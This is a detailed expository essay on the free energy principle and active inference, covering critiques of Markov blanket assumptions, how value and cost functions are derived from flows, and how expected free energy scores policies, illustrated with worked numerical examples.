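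Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) answered an earlier version of this critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They wrote of the critics' observations that "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They made three main points.

They said the principle applies only to systems that meet both definitions of a blanket and have no circulating flow linking the external and sensory states with the active and internal ones. They agreed that early versions had not made this clear. The restriction excludes the counterexample with a and ψ, which has circulating flow between its active and external states. The repair is legitimate, but it makes the principle less general.

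They also argued that the size of the gap between the belief and the best estimate doesn't matter if the gap is the same everywhere, because it then adds a constant to the free energy and doesn't change its slopes. They conceded that nothing guarantees a constant gap. They said the principle claims only that one can always read self-organising systems as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", not that these systems minimise variational free energy.

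Finally, they attributed the belief to the average internal state for a given blanket state, not to the internal state at any one moment. They compared this with how neuroscientists average many recordings of the brain's response to the same stimulus.

This last move changes the theory more than it may appear to. In the 2021 version of their critique, Biehl and colleagues note that if the most likely internal state for each blanket state encodes the belief, then the belief is a function of the blanket state and can contain nothing that the blanket lacks. They doubt we can still say that the internal states encode it. If we average over every evening on which the woman in the cabin has the same sensations, her average memory no longer includes the log. Biehl and colleagues treat this newer version as a different proposal, to which their counterexamples don't apply.

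### Are blankets common or rare?

If the principle holds only for systems with a blanket in their steady-state density, its scope depends on how many systems have one. At thermodynamic equilibrium, a system's behaviour is statistically the same forwards and backwards in time. If its inside and outside have no direct contact, its energy is the sum of one term for the inside and blanket and another for the outside and blanket. The probability therefore splits into two factors, which gives the system a blanket in its steady-state density. But an animal that eats and gives off heat is far from equilibrium.

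*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study, by Aguilera and others, of linear systems away from equilibrium. In that study, blankets appeared only when the strengths of the connections were tightly restricted. Activity reverberates around the loops that connect a system with its surroundings and creates dependencies between parts that are not connected. Friston responded that linear equations describe living things poorly, so the 2022 paper tested two well-known nonlinear systems.

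One system that Aguilera and colleagues tested was a pair of Lorenz systems, each with three variables and joined through one variable apiece. An earlier paper by Friston and others had found a blanket in such a pair, but only after replacing its true density with a bell-shaped approximation. Aguilera and colleagues ran ten million simulated trajectories and estimated how much the inside of one system reveals about the inside of the other once the two connecting variables are known, and the amount was clearly above zero. As a check on sampling error, they applied the same method to uncoupled Lorenz systems and got a value near zero. Sampling error was a concern because their grid had 25 divisions for each of six variables, or about 244 million cells, far more than the number of trajectories.

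The other test avoids sampling. Aguilera and colleagues used an Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, with six units that each take the value +1 or −1 and influence their neighbours. The model has only 64 possible states, so they could calculate the density exactly. When influences were equal in both directions, the system was at equilibrium and had a perfect blanket. They then drew unequal influences at random, ten thousand times for each setting. The further the system was from equilibrium, the further it tended to be from having a blanket. This is worrying for a theory of life because living things are far from equilibrium, though six units are very few.

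*Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (Heins and Da Costa, 2022) works out when a sparse pattern of influences produces a blanket. If the steady state is Gaussian and no circulating flow links the external and sensory states with the active and internal ones, there is a blanket when the product of two sets of numbers is zero. One set gives the circulation between external and sensory states, and the other gives the dependence that remains between sensory and internal states. In a large system where parts interact only with their neighbours, most of the numbers in both sets are zero, so non-zero numbers are seldom multiplied together.

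If two lists each have ten non-zero entries placed at random, the chance that no non-zero entries coincide is 33% when the lists have 100 places, 90% when they have 1,000 and 99% when they have 10,000. But in an animal the non-zero entries are not placed at random. Each place in the lists corresponds to one of the animal's sensory states, and a sensory cell that connects the world directly to the brain may well have a non-zero entry in both lists. Heins and Da Costa leave open whether suitable linear systems are rare, since the answer depends on which systems one expects to find in nature.

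Ramstead is more confident, citing a proof that almost all systems have blankets in the limit of very many dimensions, if we accept "soft" blankets that leak slightly. Aguilera and colleagues wrote in the same year that the appeal to high dimensions "remains a speculation". Even if the proof is right, it shows only that a large system probably has a blanket between some of its parts. Showing that one of these blankets surrounds a given animal would take a further argument.

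### Blankets over whole histories

The version with paths can handle the forgotten log. If we know the entire history of the woman's sensations and movements, we already know that she put the log on the fire, so her memory of it adds no information. Beck and Ramstead argue more generally that once we fix the boundary's path, the inside and the outside are two separate systems, each driven by a known input. They accept that this does not usually carry over to the steady state, where blankets are "rarely realized, even in systems that have actual blanket structure". This comes close to conceding what Aguilera and colleagues had found, but that finding is less damaging to a theory based on paths.

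A path blanket needs a further condition, which Beck and Ramstead's general equation for the boundary leaves out. If two people push on opposite sides of a door, and it stays still while the person on the left pushes hard, we can infer that the person on the right is probably pushing too. Knowing the door's history makes their pushes more statistically dependent, because the door responds to both. This problem goes away if only one side directly influences each blanket state. Sensory and active states satisfy this under the first definition above, as long as the noise affecting them is independent. So the division between sensing and acting helps to ensure a path blanket, and an arbitrary boundary is not enough.

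### Boundaries in the model and in the world

Even if an organism has a Markov blanket, at an instant or over its history, the blanket may not be part of the organism. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as an aid to statistical inference, to identify which variables one needs to know to predict others. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish these "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries such as the edge of a cell. They object that writers on the free energy principle use Pearl blankets to draw conclusions about Friston blankets.

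Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning but see a continuum between the two. A researcher may start with a blanket as a convenience and then add details to the model, such as how a cell makes its own membrane, until the model makes specific claims about the mechanism. They draw a similar graded distinction between being a model and having one. A Watt governor, the device that regulates the speed of a steam engine, is at most a model of its surroundings to an observer, whereas a brain may have a model. They suggest supporting the hypothesis that a brain has a model by deriving predictions from it that one would not have made otherwise.

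This standard seems sensible. Under it, the claim that a body has a model with 37 °C in it needs evidence about that particular body, because the blanket alone does not establish it.

In *The Markov blanket trick* (2021), Raja and colleagues argue, in Ramstead's paraphrase, that the principle applies only to systems with Markov blankets, and so not to some interesting systems that have none. Ramstead accepts the logic but denies that these systems lack blankets, relying on the soft blankets of large systems. Raja and colleagues also object that "internal" and "external" cannot capture every relation between an organism and its world. Ramstead suggests reading the words as "tracking" and "tracked", which suits cases like blood temperature.

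One of their difficult cases is a candle flame. Its boundary constantly shifts and gas passes through it, so no fixed set of molecules could be its blanket. Beck and Ramstead address this with an algorithm that tracks a system's small components and labels each as internal, boundary or environment. The labels can change over time, so a molecule can join the flame and later leave it. Among the labellings it considers, the algorithm favours those that make the behaviour of the whole simple to describe. Beck and Ramstead report that it correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, a Lorenz attractor and a simulated cell.

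These demonstrations show that a blanket need not stay attached to the same matter, which answers a reasonable worry about animals that replace most of their molecules. However, they are simple simulations, and none involves a real organism. Beck and Ramstead also write that the presence of a blanket indicates one possible way of dividing a system in two "and nothing else".

### What a policy needs from these assumptions

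A policy in Friston and Ao's sense is a flow, so any system that follows their equation of motion has one, whether or not it settles down. But the policy is connected to value only if the system has an ergodic density, so their derivation of value and attractors would fail completely for an organism that had no such density on any time scale. If the density holds for some variables over some months, the account covers responses such as shivering, but perhaps not discoveries such as the coat. If the density is stationary but not ergodic, each individual needs her own density, and the statistics of the species can't replace it.

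In the reinforcement learning sense, a policy belongs to an agent, so we must be able to say which changes in the world are the agent's actions and which are its observations. If no such division held even over whole histories, we would be left with only the joint flow of the organism and its surroundings, and the organism would have no policy of its own. The failure of blankets at an instant is less serious, because Beck and Ramstead can use a blanket's history to calculate the probability of each action given the observations before it, which they identify with the agent's policy. The same calculation also gives the environment a "policy", since it describes how each side responds to the other, whatever the reason for the response.

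If the free energy lemma fails, it no longer follows that anything with a blanket and a steady state must look as if it infers. Models that assume from the start that the agent infers are still usable, and Biehl and colleagues say their critique does not affect them. One example is Buckley and colleagues' model of an organism that regulates its temperature. In practical work, Friston and colleagues also begin by writing down a generative model, whose priors define the steady state that the simulated system is to reach.

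A repaired lemma would not explain those priors either, because its generative model is just the steady-state density over external and blanket states.

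## Does value determine the policy, or the policy determine value?

Suppose the woman in the cabin does have an ergodic density for her temperature, at least over a few months. Friston and Ao use such a density to define value. In control theory, values guide behaviour, as they guide the rat towards its food. Friston and Ao instead start with a policy, by which they mean an expected flow, and derive a value function from it. They write that "value is an attribute of the policy".

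### Climbing and circling

Let V(x) be the value of state x, and let ∇V be its gradient, an arrow that points in the direction in which value rises fastest. Friston and Ao write the flow as

f = (Γ + Q)∇V.

Γ is the strength of the noise, which is a matrix when there are several variables. Q is an antisymmetric matrix, so its diagonal entries are zero and each entry below the diagonal is the negative of the matching entry above it. Γ∇V moves the system towards higher value, while Q∇V, the solenoidal flow, moves it at right angles to the gradient. A frictionless pendulum circles because it has only solenoidal flow, whereas the body in the temperature example has only the Γ∇V term.

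Friston and Ao then show that exp(V) is the stationary density. If p = exp(V), then ∇p = p∇V, so the flow carries probability at the rate fp = Γ∇p + Q∇p. With this in the Fokker-Planck equation,

∂p/∂t = ∇·(Γ∇p) − ∇·(Γ∇p) − ∇·(Q∇p).

The first two terms, the spreading by noise and the gathering by the uphill flow, cancel. In two variables, with q as the upper off-diagonal entry of Q, the last term is −q ∂²p/∂x∂y + q ∂²p/∂y∂x, which is zero because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The density therefore stays the same, and value is V = ln p, the negative of surprisal.

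*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* compares the circling part to stirring cream into coffee. Once the cream has mixed evenly, stirring keeps the liquid moving without changing how much cream there is anywhere. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) proves a general version of the decomposition for noisy systems with a steady state, and identifies the circling with the part of the motion that would look different in a film run backwards.

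Value rises along the flow because its rate of change, ∇V·f, equals ∇V·Γ∇V + ∇V·Q∇V. The first term, from the climbing part, is never negative, and the second is zero because the circling part is at right angles to the gradient. For the body, V = 0.69 − 12.5(x − 37)². An hour of the flow without noise lowers the temperature from 38 °C to 37.14 °C and raises the value from −11.8 to about 0.46.

Friston and Ao conclude that every policy reduces surprisal over time. This is less of an achievement than it sounds, because V comes from the density that the policy itself produces. In practice, the person's value also doesn't keep rising, because noise keeps pushing her temperature away from the density's peak.

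### A cost function for a body temperature

To get from value to cost, Friston and Ao borrow control theory's definition of value, as minus the expected future cost. Rearranging gives

c = f·∇V + ∇·(Γ∇V).

The first term is the rate at which the flow raises value, and the second is the average effect of the noise. Cost is therefore the expected rate of increase in value, which Friston and Ao admit may sound counterintuitive. Value reflects the costs still to come, so it rises as an agent incurs some of them and fewer remain.

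In the temperature example, the flow is −2(x − 37) and the slope of V is −25(x − 37), so the first term is 50(x − 37)². The noise term is 0.08 × (−25) = −2. The cost function is

c(x) = 50(x − 37)² − 2.

The cost is −2 at 37 °C, 0 at 37.2 °C, 6 at 37.4 °C and 48 at 38 °C. It is negative within one standard deviation of 37 °C and positive outside, so it labels states as attractive or costly, as Friston and Ao say a cost function should. The total expected cost is 12 for a body that starts at 38 °C and −0.5 for one that starts at 37 °C. The difference of 12.5 exactly equals the difference in their values, as it should.

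The calculation used only the flow and the noise, and no information about what the person wants or what is good for her. We derived the cost from her behaviour, and could do the same for the bead on a spring.

The recovered cost also changes with the surroundings in a way that a preference would not. Suppose the same person moves to a draughtier house, where the noise is four times as strong, and her body still returns to 37 °C at the same rate. Her standard deviation doubles to 0.4 °C, and her cost function becomes 12.5(x − 37)² − 2. The cost of 37.3 °C falls from 2.5 in the old house to −0.9 in the new one, so a costly temperature has become attractive, although her shivering and sweating respond to temperature exactly as before.

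### One value function and two policies

If value determined the policy, two agents with the same value function would have the same flow. A simple example shows that they need not. Let an animal move in a plane around its nest at the origin, with V = −(x² + y²)/2 plus a constant, and with noise of strength 1 in every direction. The gradient is (−x, −y), so the flow is

f = (−x − qy, −y + qx).

With q = 0, the animal heads straight for the nest, while with q = 5 it also circles the nest at 5 radians per unit of time and so spirals in. The table shows both flows without noise, starting 2 units from the nest, and leaves out the constant in V.

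| Time | Position with q = 0 | Position with q = 5 | Value in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.00, 0) | (2.00, 0) | −2.00 |
| 0.25 | (1.56, 0) | (0.49, 1.48) | −1.21 |
| 0.5 | (1.21, 0) | (−0.97, 0.73) | −0.74 |
| 1 | (0.74, 0) | (0.21, −0.71) | −0.27 |

Both animals get closer to the nest at the same rate and have the same bell-shaped density around it. *A Decomposition of Irreversible Diffusion Processes Without Detailed Balance* (2012) gives a condition that confirms the densities are the same. If the flow is a matrix B times the state, the covariance Ξ of the stationary density satisfies BΞ + ΞBᵀ + 2Γ = 0. Here the identity matrix satisfies the condition for any q, because adding B to its transpose cancels the q's.

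The recovered cost is x² + y² − 2 in both cases, so even value and cost together do not determine the policy. The difference would matter a good deal to an animal, because the direct path is 2 units long and the spiral is 10.2.

Friston and Ao make the same point with a Lorenz oscillator, whose path loops around two lobes. They added weak noise, computed the ergodic density on a grid, took its logarithm as the value, and applied the formula for cost. Cost was high where the path crossed steep slopes in value. One cannot go back the other way. A system that follows Γ∇V alone drifts towards the places where the oscillator spends most time and wanders among them under the noise. In the long run, it has the same density as the oscillator, but it doesn't loop, because the looping is in Q. Friston and Ao conclude that one can derive a cost function from any flow but cannot specify every flow with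 a cost function. ("Any flow" has to mean any flow with an ergodic density.)

*Particular flows and attracting sets* (2022) takes the idea further for systems with a Markov blanket, holding the density and the noise fixed and varying only the circulation. With some kinds of circulation, the system's own states no longer move along the gradients of free energy. So the density alone doesn't even determine whether a system looks as if it is minimising free energy.

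### When the circulation varies from place to place

The derivation above treated Γ and Q as the same in every state. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) does the same when it checks the result, by moving both matrices through the derivatives as constants. If they vary, exp(V) is in general not stationary unless the flow has an extra term. Under the usual (Itô) convention for noise, component i of the flow needs the addition

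Σⱼ ∂(Γᵢⱼ + Qᵢⱼ)/∂xⱼ.

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) includes this correction for a varying Q but keeps Γ constant.

Because of the correction, value does not always rise along the flow. Suppose the animal near the nest circles at a rate that depends on its position, with q = 5x. To keep the same density, it also needs a constant downward velocity of 5. The flow at the nest is then no longer zero, even though value peaks there. One unit below the nest, the flow carries the animal further away at a speed of 4, and its value falls. The flow still raises value on average over the whole density.

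Friston and Ao exclude this case by assuming that the circling part has no divergence, so it never bunches probability up or thins it out. Yuan and Ao (2012), in *Beyond Itô versus Stratonovich*, keep the simple formula by proposing a rule for summing the noise. When noise depends on the state, an equation of motion does not fully define a process without such a rule, and mathematicians have long argued over which one to use. Yuan and Ao's rule supplies the extra term automatically, so the flow they write down always climbs, but it is no longer the average motion. They acknowledge that finding Γ, Q and V for a given flow is difficult, and describe the general step as "a protocol not a theorem".

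### Starting from the cost

The formula that links probability and value can be read in either direction. Economists often model choice with a "softmax" rule, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. If tea has a value of 1 and coffee a value of 0, the rule predicts that a customer will order tea 73% of the time. Someone who watches the customer order tea 73% of the time can use the same rule to infer that tea is worth 1 more than coffee, but values inferred this way summarise the choices rather than explain them. Friston and Ao point out that their probability density is close to this rule.

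Control theory has a similar relation to their derivation. In continuous time, the Bellman equation becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. Without noise, and with Friston and Ao's signs, it says

max over u of f(x, u)·∇V(x) = c(x),

where u is the control, the part of the motion that the agent can choose. Apart from the maximum, this is the formula that gave us the cost of a temperature, minus the noise term. There, we knew the flow and the value, and the cost came out. Here, the engineer supplies the cost, along with a model of what each control does. The unknowns are V and the best u, and the maximum provides the extra condition that is needed to find both.

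The model of what each control does matters to Friston and Ao's argument. For example, a fish trying to stay at one spot might have a loss equal to half its squared distance from the spot plus half its squared swimming speed. In still water, with the same noise as before, its best policy is to swim straight towards the spot at a speed equal to the distance. The best policy is the same in a whirlpool that turns around the spot at 5 radians per unit of time, but the resulting flow is a spiral instead of a straight path. A fish that swam the spiral by its own effort in still water would have an average loss of 27 instead of 2.

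So a cost function can determine the policy in the reinforcement learning sense of a map from states to actions, while the water supplies the circulation. Friston and Ao are right that value alone doesn't specify the flow. But their stronger claim, that optimal control can only account for agents that end up at rest, holds only if the flow must have the form Γ∇V. A bird with a minimum flying speed, for example, has to keep moving even if it wants to be as close as possible to its nest.

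If a cost function can depend on actions as well as states, it can specify any policy by penalizing every departure from that policy. But this is trivial, because the cost function then already contains the policy. Active inference does something similar when it puts a flow into the generative model and has the agent act to remove deviations from that flow.

Friston and Ao also propose a way to get from cost to policy without a value function, though the modeller still has to choose the cost. In their equation of motion, which they try out on a simulated car, cost acts as friction with its sign reversed, so the body speeds up in costly places and slows down in attractive ones. The density can then have peaks only where the cost is negative. In this method, cost means the divergence of the flow, which is positive where neighbouring paths spread apart and negative where they converge. This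 is a different quantity from the cost they recovered from the Lorenz oscillator. The divergence in the temperature example is −2 everywhere, so 38 °C has a cost of −2 on this definition and 48 on the earlier one.

### Reward or evidence?

Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) argue in *What is value* that value is evidence rather than accumulated reward. They define the value of an observation s as ln P(s | m), the logarithm of its probability under the agent's model m. Statisticians call P(s | m) the evidence for the model. An agent that samples what its model predicts therefore gathers evidence for the model and, on this definition, value.

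Proponents of active inference call the older approach tautological because it defines optimal behaviour as whatever maximises value, and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. The charge is fair when a researcher infers the reward function from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, but less fair when the reward can be measured separately, as drops of juice can. The theory that a rat is working for juice predicts that the rat will change its route when someone moves the juice, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

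The same charge applies more strongly to value as log density. Friston and colleagues made a similar point in 2009, when they wrote that a phenotype exists because its density has low entropy, and its density has low entropy because it exists. They said it would be "tautological" to call such agents optimal. The log density can still yield predictions. If we measure the spread of someone's temperature and the strength of the noise, and assume there is no circulation, we can predict that at 38 °C she will start to cool at 2 °C per hour. That prediction describes how her temperature behaves without explaining why.

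The 2012 paper describes the difference in direction using two equations named after Andrey Kolmogorov. The forward equation, also called the Fokker-Planck equation, describes where the system will tend to be, given its dynamics. Friston and colleagues derive value from its solution, without mentioning cost. The backward equation gives the values of states based on the costs of the final outcomes they lead to, so solving it requires specifying those costs first.

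To show that active inference can reproduce any optimal policy, Friston and colleagues start with an agent that has a reward function and a policy that maximises its reward. They then give a second agent the prior belief that its states will change as they would under that policy. The second agent chooses the action whose sensory consequences are most probable given this belief, so it behaves like the first. The rat three steps from food would expect to be two steps away next, and it would take a step to make this true. It would no longer need the values 7, 8 and 9, but someone had to solve the Bellman equation, or already know the optimal policy, to give it the right expectation. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that active inference does not solve the control problem explicitly.

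They support the exchange of costs for priors with the complete class theorem, which says that every admissible decision rule (roughly, one that no other rule beats in every situation) is optimal for at least one pair of a prior and a cost function. The pair need not be unique. Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs 1. One person thinks the probability of rain is 0.3 and getting wet would cost 5. Another thinks the probability is 0.75 and getting wet would cost 2. Both expect to lose 1.5 without an umbrella, so both take one, and an observer cannot tell from that choice which pair produced it. The theorem therefore lets a modeller move information from the cost function into the prior, but the information has to be in one or the other from the start.

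### Are valuable states just frequent ones?

Friston and Ao write that "valuable states are just states the agent frequents". In 2009, Friston and colleagues had said much the same about rewards. This is harmless as a definition, but it has some obvious problems as a claim about what people ordinarily mean by value, or about what an animal is trying to achieve.

Suppose a keeper holds a fox in a cage for 23 hours a day and lets it into a run for the other hour. The cage then has a higher value than the run by ln 23, or about 3.1. If the keeper leaves the gate open one day and the fox runs off for good, the value of the cage collapses, although the fox may not have changed. A reinforcement learning theorist would say that the cage never had much value for the fox, which had no available action that led anywhere better.

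Friston and Ao could reply that their flow describes the agent and its surroundings together, so the bars are part of the policy. This is consistent, but then we cannot use the value function to predict what the fox would do without the bars. Economists who infer preferences from behaviour avoid this problem by considering only choices between available options, a restriction that Friston and Ao's definition lacks.

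A better reply uses the 2012 definition, in which value depends on the agent's model. If the fox's model assigns a high probability to roaming through woods, the cage is surprising however long the fox has been in it, and the fox will leave when it can. But the valuable states are then the ones the fox expects, which may not be the ones it often visits. The fox's behaviour also depends on how quickly its expectations adapt. Friston and colleagues proposed in 2009 that putting an agent in a new environment can change its behaviour, because it learns new expectations there. If the cage were opened after a year and the fox stayed, that would fit the proposal. If the fox left, that would suggest that some of its expectations are hard to unlearn.

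The addict is a harder case, because nothing holds her in place. Suppose a woman smokes twenty cigarettes a day, wishes she didn't, and pays for a course to help her stop. By Friston and Ao's definition, smoking has a high value while she smokes and a low one after she has stopped. The definition gives us no way to describe her as mistaken earlier or better off now. If a theory separates the reward an agent receives from the reward it predicts, we can at least propose that nicotine has led her to overestimate how rewarding the next cigarette will be. That explanation might be wrong, but we can't even express it if value is just the logarithm of a density, because there is no separate quantity for the value to overestimate.

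Caution is also needed because a value defined by probability density depends on the coordinates we choose. In the example of the animal and its nest, the most valuable position is the nest. But if we describe the same animal by its distance r from the nest, the density is proportional to r exp(−r²/2), since there is more space at larger distances. This density peaks at r = 1 and is zero at r = 0, so the nest is now the least valuable place, although the animal's behaviour is the same. What the animal values should not depend on whether we record its position or its distance from the nest.

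### Where the policy enters

After deriving value from the flow, Friston and Ao write that "we have no idea about where the policy comes from". They know only that it provides a solution to the Fokker-Planck equation. A little more algebra could not have filled this gap, because the policy is an input to every step. The flow and the noise give the density, the logarithm of the density gives the value, and the value, flow and noise together give the cost.

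Running the steps backwards doesn't help much. Someone who starts from a value function has to explain where it came from, and also has to choose Γ and Q before there is a flow, as the two paths to the nest show. Someone who starts from a cost function, as Friston and Ao do when they assume that agents inherit one, has to explain where the cost function came from.

If we replace 37 °C with 20 °C in the temperature example, every step of the derivation still works, and it describes a body for which 20 °C is the most valuable temperature and 37 °C has extremely low value.

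## How does present-day active inference choose a policy?

Minimising surprisal one moment at a time would keep the woman in the cabin beside her dying fire. In present-day active inference, the agent avoids this by scoring whole policies in advance. A policy here is a sequence of actions, such as "put on boots, fetch wood, feed the fire", which some recent papers call a plan. Each policy's score is its expected free energy, and lower is better.

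### What the modeller writes down

Time moves in discrete steps. At each step, the world is in one of a finite number of hidden states and produces an observation. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, specify such a model with five sets of probabilities:

- the probability of each observation in each hidden state
- the probability of moving from one state to another, for each action
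- the prior preferences, which give high probability to the observations the agent seeks
- the agent's initial estimate of the hidden state
- the habit prior, which gives each policy a probability before the agent has considered where it leads

The modeller also needs a list of candidate policies. Parr and Friston's example is a rat in a T-shaped maze with four locations: the centre, a left arm, a right arm, and a place with a coloured cue. In one version of the maze, the reward is in the left arm nine times in ten, and in the other version it is in the right arm nine times in ten. The cue's colour depends on the version. The rat starts in the centre, can move twice, and can't leave an arm once it has entered. This leaves ten policies. Two go straight into an arm, and the other eight spend the first move at the centre or the cue and then go to any of the four locations.

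### Expected free energy

The agent uses its model to predict which states s and observations o would follow from a policy π. Let q(o | π) be the predicted probability of an observation, p(o | s) its probability in state s, and p\*(o) its probability under the prior preferences. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, define the expected free energy for one step as the average, over the predicted states and observations, of

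ln q(o | π) − ln p\*(o) − ln p(o | s).

For a longer policy, the agent adds up the scores of the steps.

Grouping the first two terms gives

G(π) = D( q(o | π) ‖ p\*(o) ) + average entropy of p(o | s).

The divergence, called risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The entropy, called ambiguity, is high when the agent expects to be in states where it could observe almost anything.

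Grouping the first and third terms instead leaves −ln p\*(o), whose average is the surprisal the agent expects under its preferences. The other two combine through Bayes' rule, because p(o | s) / q(o | π) equals q(s | o, π) / q(s | π), the factor by which an observation changes the probability of a state. So

G(π) = expected surprisal under the preferences − expected information gain,

where information gain is the divergence of the agent's estimate after the observation from its estimate before. The two forms are always equal. A policy does well if it leads to preferred observations, and also if it teaches the agent something about hidden states.

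### Two policies for finding food

Suppose an agent's preferences assign probability 0.9 to having food and 0.1 to having none. Policy A yields food with probability 0.8 and policy B with probability 0.3. The agent can see without error whether it has food, so there is no ambiguity and the score is just the risk. For policy A, the risk is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.04.

| Policy | Probability of food | Expected surprisal | Information gain | Expected free energy |
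|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.64 | 0.61 | 1.03 |

To turn scores into choices, the agent uses a softmax rule:

P(π) ∝ h(π) exp(−γ G(π)).

Here h is the habit prior and γ is the precision, which sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. Sweeney and colleagues derive the rule by minimising the average score plus 1/γ times the divergence of the choice probabilities from the habit prior. With no habits and a precision of 1, the odds for A are exp(1.03 − 0.04) = 2.7, so the agent chooses A with probability 0.73. At a precision of 4, the probability is 0.98.

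If we reverse the preferences, so that getting no food has probability 0.9, and leave the rest of the model unchanged, the scores become 1.36 for A and 0.15 for B. The agent now chooses A with probability 0.23. The rule turns preferences into choices in the same way whether or not those preferences would keep an animal alive.

If the example also included a policy C that yields food every time, its expected free energy would be ln(1/0.9) = 0.11. This is worse than policy A's 0.04, so the agent would slightly favour an 80% chance of food over a certainty. The agent treats its preferences partly as frequencies to match, so the best possible policy would yield food exactly 90% of the time and score zero. More extreme preferences avoid this. If they give food a probability of 0.999, policy C scores 0.001 and policy A scores 0.88.

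### Habits

The habit prior can outweigh the scores. Suppose the agent has a habit prior of 0.8 for policy B. At a precision of 1, it chooses A with probability 0.40 instead of 0.73. At a precision of 4, it chooses A with probability 0.93, because the scores outweigh the habit.

In Parr and Friston's model, the habit prior is fixed. Sweeney and colleagues describe how an agent can learn it by counting its own past actions, which gives a higher prior probability to actions it has taken often. Suppose the agent starts without habits and replaces its habit prior with its latest choice probabilities after every round. It chooses A with probability 0.73 in the first round, 0.88 in the second and 0.95 in the third. If its preferences were reversed, the same process would make B habitual.

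This makes a modest contribution to explaining policies. It accounts for how an agent comes to do something without deliberating, and why the habit might outlast the circumstances that produced it. But the habit came from earlier choices, which the agent's preferences determined.

### Going to look at the cue

The maze, unlike the food example, shows why anyone would want an information term. The rat first thinks the two versions of the maze are equally likely, so it has a 50% chance of finding the reward if it goes straight to either arm. The fixed sequence "cue, then left" also ends in the reward only 50% of the time, so the rat's preferences alone give it no reason to visit the cue.

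The rat goes to the cue first because of information gain. The cue shows which version of the maze the rat is in, which gives ln 2 = 0.69 nats of information. Visiting an arm gives 0.37 nats, if the reward appears one time in ten in the wrong arm. The centre gives none, since the colour there is random. In Parr and Friston's simulation, the rat went to the cue, saw the colour, updated its estimate, and then went to the arm where the reward was likely to be.

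The rat needs the information term partly because its policies are fixed sequences. A planner that could evaluate "go to the cue, then to whichever arm it indicates" would expect to find the reward 90% of the time, and would visit the cue for that reason alone. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) examines this limitation using a short route with an obstacle in either the left or the right passage. A planner restricted to fixed sequences scores "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately, and each may fail. It cannot evaluate the plan of entering, looking, and then taking the clear passage.

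An earlier method, Sophisticated Inference, deals with this by searching a tree of possible futures and choosing later actions separately on each branch. Nuijten and de Vries get a similar result by inferring future states and actions jointly. They test this in a maze where visiting a cue reveals the goal's location but then moves the agent to one of five places at random. A fixed next move reaches the goal from only one of the five. With a reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the wrong place, a fixed move yields −0.6 on average, while a safe alternative yields 0.33. An agent that chooses its move after seeing where it landed can get the full reward.

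In the reported results, only methods with both an information term and state-dependent actions solved the maze. This seems to conflict with the point about the planner that needs no information term. The conflict probably arises because later actions in the maze model could depend on the true goal location even if the agent had not visited the cue, so a planner without an information term had no reason to visit it.

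When later actions depend on the states the agent reaches, the result is a policy in the reinforcement learning sense, a map from states to actions. The senses of "policy" are therefore closer here than in Friston and Ao's account.

### Does the score follow from the principle?

Everything so far would work equally well if someone had invented expected free energy because it gives sensible behaviour. Sweeney and colleagues call the assumption that agents minimise it "a modeling postulate", comparable to decision theory's assumption that agents maximise expected utility. But proponents of active inference have often claimed that expected free energy follows from the free energy principle. The several attempts to show this rest on quite different assumptions.

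Parr and Friston set out an early version of the argument by contradiction. Suppose a creature minimises free energy but does not believe that it will select policies with low expected free energy. It would then infer and pursue policies that do not minimise free energy, which contradicts the assumption that it minimises free energy.

The argument uses "free energy" in two senses. Suppose a creature's only belief about its behaviour is that it always turns left. It turns left, its senses confirm that it has, and its variational free energy is low. It may be heading off a cliff, with very high expected free energy, but this is a contradiction only if we define a free-energy-minimising creature as one that minimises *expected* free energy, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

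In Parr and Friston's derivation, ordinary variational free energy has no term for observations that have not yet happened. For future steps, it contains only the divergence between the agent's estimate of future states and what its model predicts. The agent can bring this divergence close to zero for any policy, so policies A and B in the food example would tie. Parr and Friston call this an "unsatisfying result" and avoid it by assuming that agents select the policy they expect to lead to the lowest free energy.

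The same paper then proposes an alternative, generalised free energy, which treats future observations as hidden variables with the preferences as their prior. This would let perception and planning minimise a single quantity, with no separate assumption about which policies an agent favours.

This needs two other assumptions. One is that the agent's preferences belong in its model of the future, so it believes in advance that things will go well. Both rats in the simulation behaved the same way, but the rat with generalised free energy expected from the start to end up in one of the arms that might hold the reward, while the standard rat expected to stay at the cue.

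The other assumption is that the joint entropy of the unknown variables, which appears in the usual free energy, can be replaced by the sum of the separate entropies of states and observations. Because states and observations are dependent, this sum exceeds the joint entropy by exactly the information gain, which is how the information term enters the formula. Parr and Friston, who make this substitution, acknowledge this, but it means that the drive to explore comes from their choice of functional and not from the free energy principle.

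In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley looked for the natural extension of variational free energy into the future. They required it to keep the properties that make the original useful: minimising it should bring the agent's estimate closer to the true posterior, and it should bound the evidence for future observations. They call their candidate the free energy of the future. Expected information gain has a positive sign in this quantity but a negative sign in expected free energy.

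The food example illustrates the objection. As in the fish example, free energy equals surprisal once perception has minimized it, so the free energy an agent should expect is the expected surprisal. This is 0.54 for policy A and 1.64 for policy B, which gives A a probability of 0.75. Free energy was supposed to be an upper bound on surprisal, but the published score is lower than the expected surprisal by the information gain.

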